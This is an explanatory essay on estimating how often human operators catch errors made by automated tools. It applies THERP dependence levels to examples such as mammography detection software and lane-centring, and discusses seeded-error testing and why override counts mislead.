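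Nuclear analysts often lack data too. Swain and Guttmann developed the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for them and published it in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). The method starts with the chance *u* that a person fails at a task considered alone. It then raises that chance to allow for an earlier failure:

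P(failure after an earlier failure) = u + d × (1 − u)

The number *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 (the earlier failure makes no difference) to 1 (the second failure is certain). Analysts choose one of five levels. An analyst can apply the method to a model's output by treating the model's error as the earlier failure and the operator's check as the second task.

The table assumes that operators working alone would get 5% of the relevant cases wrong. Its last column assumes that the system can tolerate one uncaught error in 10,000 cases.

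| Dependence | *d* | Errors the operator misses | Catch rate | Highest tolerable error rate for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5% | 95% | 1 in 500 |
| Low | 1/20 | 9.75% | 90.25% | 1 in 975 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 18.6% | 81.4% | 1 in 1,857 |
| High | 1/2 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1 in 5,250 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |

At high dependence, for instance, the sum is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. An analyst who assumes zero dependence when it is high will accept a model that makes more than ten times the acceptable number of errors.

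A 1980 draft of the handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, illustrates the levels of dependence with a tax return. A firm that prepares a return from a customer's records depends completely on them, because it can't detect a believable mistake in them. Someone who checks his own sums by repeating them in the same order has high dependence, since he will probably repeat his slips. If he adds the column from bottom to top, dependence is low, though he may still misread the same badly written digit. If he starts again the next day, his arithmetic is practically independent. But he may well misinterpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so the draft recommends assuming high or complete dependence for that error.

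A reader who judges an image before seeing any marks is like the taxpayer who starts afresh, except that the tool has analyzed the same image, so the reader and the tool can still make the same mistake. When an analyst is unsure between two levels, the draft advises using the higher one.

Analysts can also estimate probabilities directly instead of using the levels. In another example from the draft, a technician sets up test equipment wrongly and then uses it to adjust three instruments. The analysts estimated that he would fail to notice a small error one time in ten, but a large one only one time in 1,000, because large adjustments would make him suspicious. Operators can likewise be more likely to miss a model's errors when the output looks plausible, so one level for all of its errors would be too crude.

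### How well the levels fit

High dependence means that operators get such cases right half as often as they would unaided. Results on missed cancers come close to this. In the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers found 46% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 21% with it. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the figures were 71% and 39%. In Skitka's study, students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3%. This gives a *d* of about 0.39, between moderate and high. High dependence therefore seems a reasonable default when a system silently misses something, although three experiments can't establish a general rule.

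The default works only if *u* describes the cases that the model gets wrong. In the 2004 study, unaided readers missed 32% of all cancers. Using that figure as *u* and assuming high dependence gives a predicted miss rate of 66% for unmarked cancers. Readers actually missed 79% of them, because those cancers were also harder to find. An analyst who has only an average across all cases should therefore choose a higher dependence level or a higher *u*.

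The values assigned to the dependence levels have little empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann called them interim values in the 1980 draft. They had rejected an earlier scheme in which low dependence meant a failure rate of about 25%, because they thought the jump from zero dependence was much too large. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the values had no documented technical basis and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

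Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from the errors of students operating a simulated reactor. Their eight example pairs of actions gave values from about 0.2 to 1, all above the handbook's figures for low and moderate dependence. But each value rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions. A pair in which no student failed at both would have given a value of zero, and the examples include no such pair. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary.

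The handbook defines dependence between tasks that people perform, so applying it to a person who checks a machine extends its scope. The NRC has since published IDHEAS-DEP, a method that models how the first failure changes the context in which people take the next action. This is closer to the four questions above and may suit a model's output better. Until someone measures the rates, even a rough level of dependence is better than assuming that the operator's check is independent.

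### Where the three views disagree

The next table applies each view to seven deviations. The mammography figures refer to the example of 100,000 women, among whom the tool leaves 60 cancers unmarked. The 5% for the lane-centring function is an invented rate at which drivers steering by hand would follow the same misleading line. The analyst has assumed high dependence for this function.

| Deviation | Operator as safeguard | Operator's errors depend on the output | Hazard in the interaction | Decision |
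|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer left unmarked | Readers still find 39%, so the risk is partly controlled | Readers miss 37 of the 60 with the tool and 17 without it | A missing mark reassures the reader, even if the tool failed to run | Record as urgent |
| Image wrongly cleared with high confidence | Depends on how many such errors readers catch | Confidence may make readers surer of a mistake | The display hides how often confident answers are wrong | Record separately from other misses |
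| Frequent false marks | Low priority, because readers dismiss many of them | Readers may clear more of these women with the tool than alone | Marks take time and teach readers to dismiss them | Record as a cause of missed cancers and needless recalls |
| Cancer marked correctly, but reader dismisses the mark | Absent, because the output is right | Counts if readers dismiss it more often than they would miss it alone | The surrounding false marks help to cause the dismissal | Record under the false marks |
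| Function follows the wrong line | Drivers correct 47.5% | Drivers go wrong 53% of the time, up from 5% | The same paint misleads driver and car | Record as urgent |
| Function steers hard towards the next lane | Low priority if tests show that drivers can hold the wheel | Drivers who rest their hands may react later | The driver has no warning before the pull | Record, and test with drivers |
| Function steers correctly for an hour | Absent, because the output is right | Counts if drivers then take over later than they would react by hand | The driver learns to expect the car to cope | Record as a cause of late takeover |

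Analysts disagree more about the remedy for an unmarked cancer than about the danger. One who treats the reader as a safeguard would ask for a tool that leaves fewer cancers unmarked. One who compares aided readers with unaided ones would suggest changing how the clinic uses the tool, and one who studies how readers and the tool interact would suggest telling readers when the tool has failed to analyse an image.

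Analysts who use an average catch rate can miss the danger of confident errors. Suppose (with invented rates) that the tool makes equal numbers of low-confidence and high-confidence errors, and that readers catch 60% of the former and 20% of the latter. The average is 40% whether the confident errors are harmless or deadly. Recording confident errors as a separate hazard avoids this problem.

Frequent false marks can also cause missed cancers. The tool in the example makes nearly 7,000 false marks and 540 correct ones. If the false marks led readers to dismiss another 5% of the correct ones (an invented rate), the programme would miss 27 more cancers, compared with the 20 the tool added when it failed to mark a cancer. An analyst who counted needless recalls as the only harm from false marks could therefore overlook their worst effect.

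People disagree most sharply about whether to record correct outputs that mislead operators, because these don't appear on a list of errors. Comparing operators with and without the system can reveal the harm, but only if the comparison includes cases where the output was correct.

A sensible rule is to record every output error that could plausibly lead to harm, even if operators will probably catch it. Leaving out such an error would hide the assumption that operators will catch it, as happened when Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with MCAS quickly. How often operators catch an error should affect how urgently engineers deal with it, and the log should state where that rate came from.

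Some deviations still need no entry. If the tool's marks arrive after the reader has signed her report and nobody looks at the case again, they change nothing, and the clinic can rely on its figures for unaided readers. If the clinic expects her to reopen the case, late marks need an entry, since she may have lost interest by then or the clinic may already have sent a letter. The maker therefore can't decide for its customers whether late marks need an entry.

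### Measuring catch rates with seeded errors

*Seeded errors* are wrong outputs that testers plant. Because the testers know which outputs are wrong, they can count how many the operators correct. They should plant the kinds of error on the hazard list and mix them with correct outputs in realistic proportions. They also need a comparison group of operators who work without the system.

Airports have long run a similar test during ordinary work. *Threat image projection* inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. If the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. It records every hit and miss, and European rules require extra training for screeners whose results fall below a threshold.

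In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threat images that 728 screeners had seen at a European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided screeners missed more than one in ten. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance.

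Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Under this formula, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 171 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. Buser and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. A hospital would therefore need far more data to decide which readers to send for retraining than to record an average in its hazard log.

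The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study by other researchers found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The airport study is good evidence that planted images measure a real skill, but a score can rank screeners correctly and still overstate how many real threats they would find.

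The screeners in this study used X-ray machines that did not detect explosives automatically, so their scores measure how well people find threats unaided. To measure a catch rate, an airport would have to plant threats that an automatic detector had supposedly missed. Maguire and Dunn planned a test somewhat closer to this, in which checked-baggage screeners used a machine that detected explosives and had to decide whether each alarm was genuine.

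A screening programme could adapt the method by adding old mammograms to a reader's normal work, including some with cancers that the tool had actually left unmarked. After the reader answered, the screen would show that the case was a test, so the answer would not affect any woman's care. If one case in 200 were a test, the reader's workload would rise by about 0.5%.

Carmakers can't deliberately introduce steering errors on public roads, because a driver who missed one could crash. In simulators and on test tracks, they can measure how many drivers correct the error in time and compare them with people driving by hand. As in controllability tests, each driver gives only one good measurement. If 50 of 100 drivers correct the error, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

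### Why override counts mislead

*Overrides*, the occasions on which operators reject an output, are much easier to count than wrong outputs because the software can log them automatically. But the count doesn't show how many outputs were wrong. Two operators could each see 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each override 40. One might reject 40 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 80%, while the other rejects five wrong outputs and 35 right ones, a catch rate of 10%.

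Gadala's doctoral thesis *Automation bias* (2017) similarly distinguishes measures of how often people agree with a tool from measures of how often they detect its failures. Acceptance rates measure agreement, but a hazard analysis needs measures of detection.

Trends in override counts can also mislead. Suppose an update halves the wrong outputs from 50 to 25, but readers now trust the tool more and catch 40% of them instead of 80%. Overrides of wrong outputs fall from 40 to 10, which looks like an improvement, but uncorrected wrong outputs rise from 10 to 15.

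Override logs are worst at capturing silent misses, because there may be nothing on the screen to override. If someone reading a mammogram finds a cancer that the software didn't mark, they recall the woman, and a log of rejected marks won't include the miss. If a driver steers away from a barrier that the driver-assistance function missed, the data may show only that the driver switched the function off, as it would for a driver leaving the motorway.

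Override counts are still useful for finding cases to investigate. A hospital can follow up on rejected outputs to see who was right, but it also has to check a sample of accepted ones. Someone who hasn't seen the output should do that check, since a reviewer who has seen it might make the same mistake.

### Objections to seeded errors

The main objection to measuring catch rates with planted errors is that the rates could be too high for normal work. Testers plant errors far more often than errors occur in normal use, and people find rare targets harder to detect than common ones. At the European airport, planted threats appeared on 2.9% of images, and real bombs are far rarer.

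One way to keep the measured catch rate valid is to plant errors permanently, so that the operator always works at the tested error frequency. Threat image projection does this partly to keep screeners used to finding threats. The planting then becomes a safety measure itself, so a hospital that stopped it to save money would also have to remove the catch rate from its hazard log.

If testers can't plant errors permanently, they can spread them across many people. With one error in 200 cases, a single reader would need 20,000 cases to see 100 errors, or about 333 hours at 60 cases an hour. Twenty readers would need only 1,000 cases each, or about 17 hours. This gives the group's average catch rate, which a hazard log needs, but it can't identify a weak reader. Testers can also plant errors at two frequencies. If the catch rate falls as errors get rarer, the lower catch rate is probably still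 too high for the real system.

Gadala describes an experiment in which people who encountered a tool's errors only at the beginning or end of a session relied on it more than people who encountered errors throughout. The share of planted errors that operators catch may therefore depend on whether testers put them all at the start of a shift or spread them out.

Planted errors can also look artificial. In an earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. A flaw can reveal the threat, which would make the screener seem more careful than she is. Using the model's own past errors avoids most of this problem, but testers can use only the errors that someone has found. Cancers that both the tool and every reader missed will not be in the test.

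Another objection is that catch rates change. Gadala cites a study in which detection software found about eight extra cancers a year at first but only one or two in later years. In another study he cites, radiologists could predict where the software would place its marks after seeing 20 cases. A rate that a maker measured before launch may therefore be wrong within months.

A catch rate can go out of date, so the log should give the date of the measurement, the software version and how long the operators had used it. The hospital should measure again after each update. Planted cases make repeat measurements fairly cheap for a screening programme. A carmaker would have to invite owners back to a simulator after several months of driving, which is slower and more expensive. If the carmaker doesn't do this, the analyst can use a THERP dependence level instead. High dependence is a safer assumption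 for a silent error than the rate that new drivers achieved.
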